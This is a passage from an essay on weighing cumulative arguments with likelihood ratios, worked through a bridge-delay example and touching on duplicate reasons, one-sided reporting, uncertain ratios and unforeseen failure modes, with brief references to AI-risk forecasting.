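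All four reasons about the bridge look convergent. But the newspaper took its story from the progress report, so the headline is a restatement, and its ratio falls to 1 once you have counted the report. The driver's two remarks share a source. If he is repeating a false rumour, both are probably wrong, so suppose the second adds only 1.2. The total is now

3 × 2 × 1 × 1.2 = 7.2, or 88 per cent

The next step is to look just as hard for reasons to expect the bridge on time. The mayor has promised that it will be ready, but mayors promise this whether or not a bridge will be late, so the ratio is 1. If you had learned that the contractor was hiring a night shift, and judged this half as likely for a late bridge as for one on time, the probability that the bridge will be late would have dropped to 78 per cent. Asking an opponent for reasons may work even better. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues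 did something like this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, bringing together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger from AI.

Finally you take reasons away. The table assumes that you found only the mayor's promise on the other side.

| What you take away | Remaining ratio | Chance of a late opening |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2 | 88% |
| The progress report | 7.2 | 88% |
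| One of the driver's remarks | 6 | 86% |
| Both of the driver's remarks | 3 | 75% |
| The report and the headline | 2.4 | 71% |

Removing one reason at a time makes the case look sturdier than it is when one reason restates another. If only the report is removed, the headline that restates it counts at its full ratio of 3, and the answer doesn't change. Removing both together shows how much the answer depends on them.

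The bus company's reason for postponing the route also matters. If it postponed the route because it had read the progress report, all four reasons belong to one group, and an error in the report would return your estimate to 50 per cent. You would learn more by calling the company than by finding a fifth reason in the newspaper.

### Signs of a cumulative case

Someone making a cumulative case can say which premise each reason supports and how much weaker the case would be without it. The premises most in doubt have the most reasons supporting them. Merging duplicate reasons weakens the conclusion only a little, and the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on any one group of reasons. The person making the case also gives an overall estimate, or at least a range, that others can dispute.

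A kitchen-sink argument is easiest to recognize when someone challenges it. Each time a critic refutes one reason, the author offers another and remains just as confident, which shows that the confidence did not depend on the refuted reasons.

A long list of arguments that all favour one side is also suspicious, even if the claim is true. Suppose ten independent tests each point to the right answer two times in three, which gives every favourable result a likelihood ratio of 2. If the claim is true, all ten will favour it less than 2 per cent of the time. Someone who reports only ten favourable results has probably left out unfavourable ones.

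### Where the procedure works badly

Sometimes nobody can estimate the ratios. Suppose people agree only that each of four apparently independent reasons has a ratio somewhere between 1 and 3. The product could be anywhere from 1 to 81, which turns even odds into a probability between 50 and 99 per cent. Finding duplicates still narrows the range. If two of the reasons turn out to restate the other two, the top falls to 90 per cent. But a range that wide can't settle an argument, and picking its midpoint would hide how little is known.

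The procedure doesn't determine the starting odds either. Someone who knows that nine in ten of the city's projects open on time would start at 1 to 9 and reach 44 per cent with the same four reasons.

Other evidence, like Andrew Marvell's poems, has no weight when each piece is taken separately. It is then better to compare two complete readings by how well each accounts for all the poems at once than to assign a ratio to every item.

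Reasons that nobody has thought of are a more serious gap. Jackson and colleagues observe that traditional risk analysis works when engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail, which they cannot do for general-purpose AI. A branch labelled "other" reminds readers that the list is incomplete, but its number is a guess about reasons its author has not imagined.

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If the newspaper prints a convincing case that the bridge will be late, the contractor may hire the night shift after all, and the bridge may open on 1 June.
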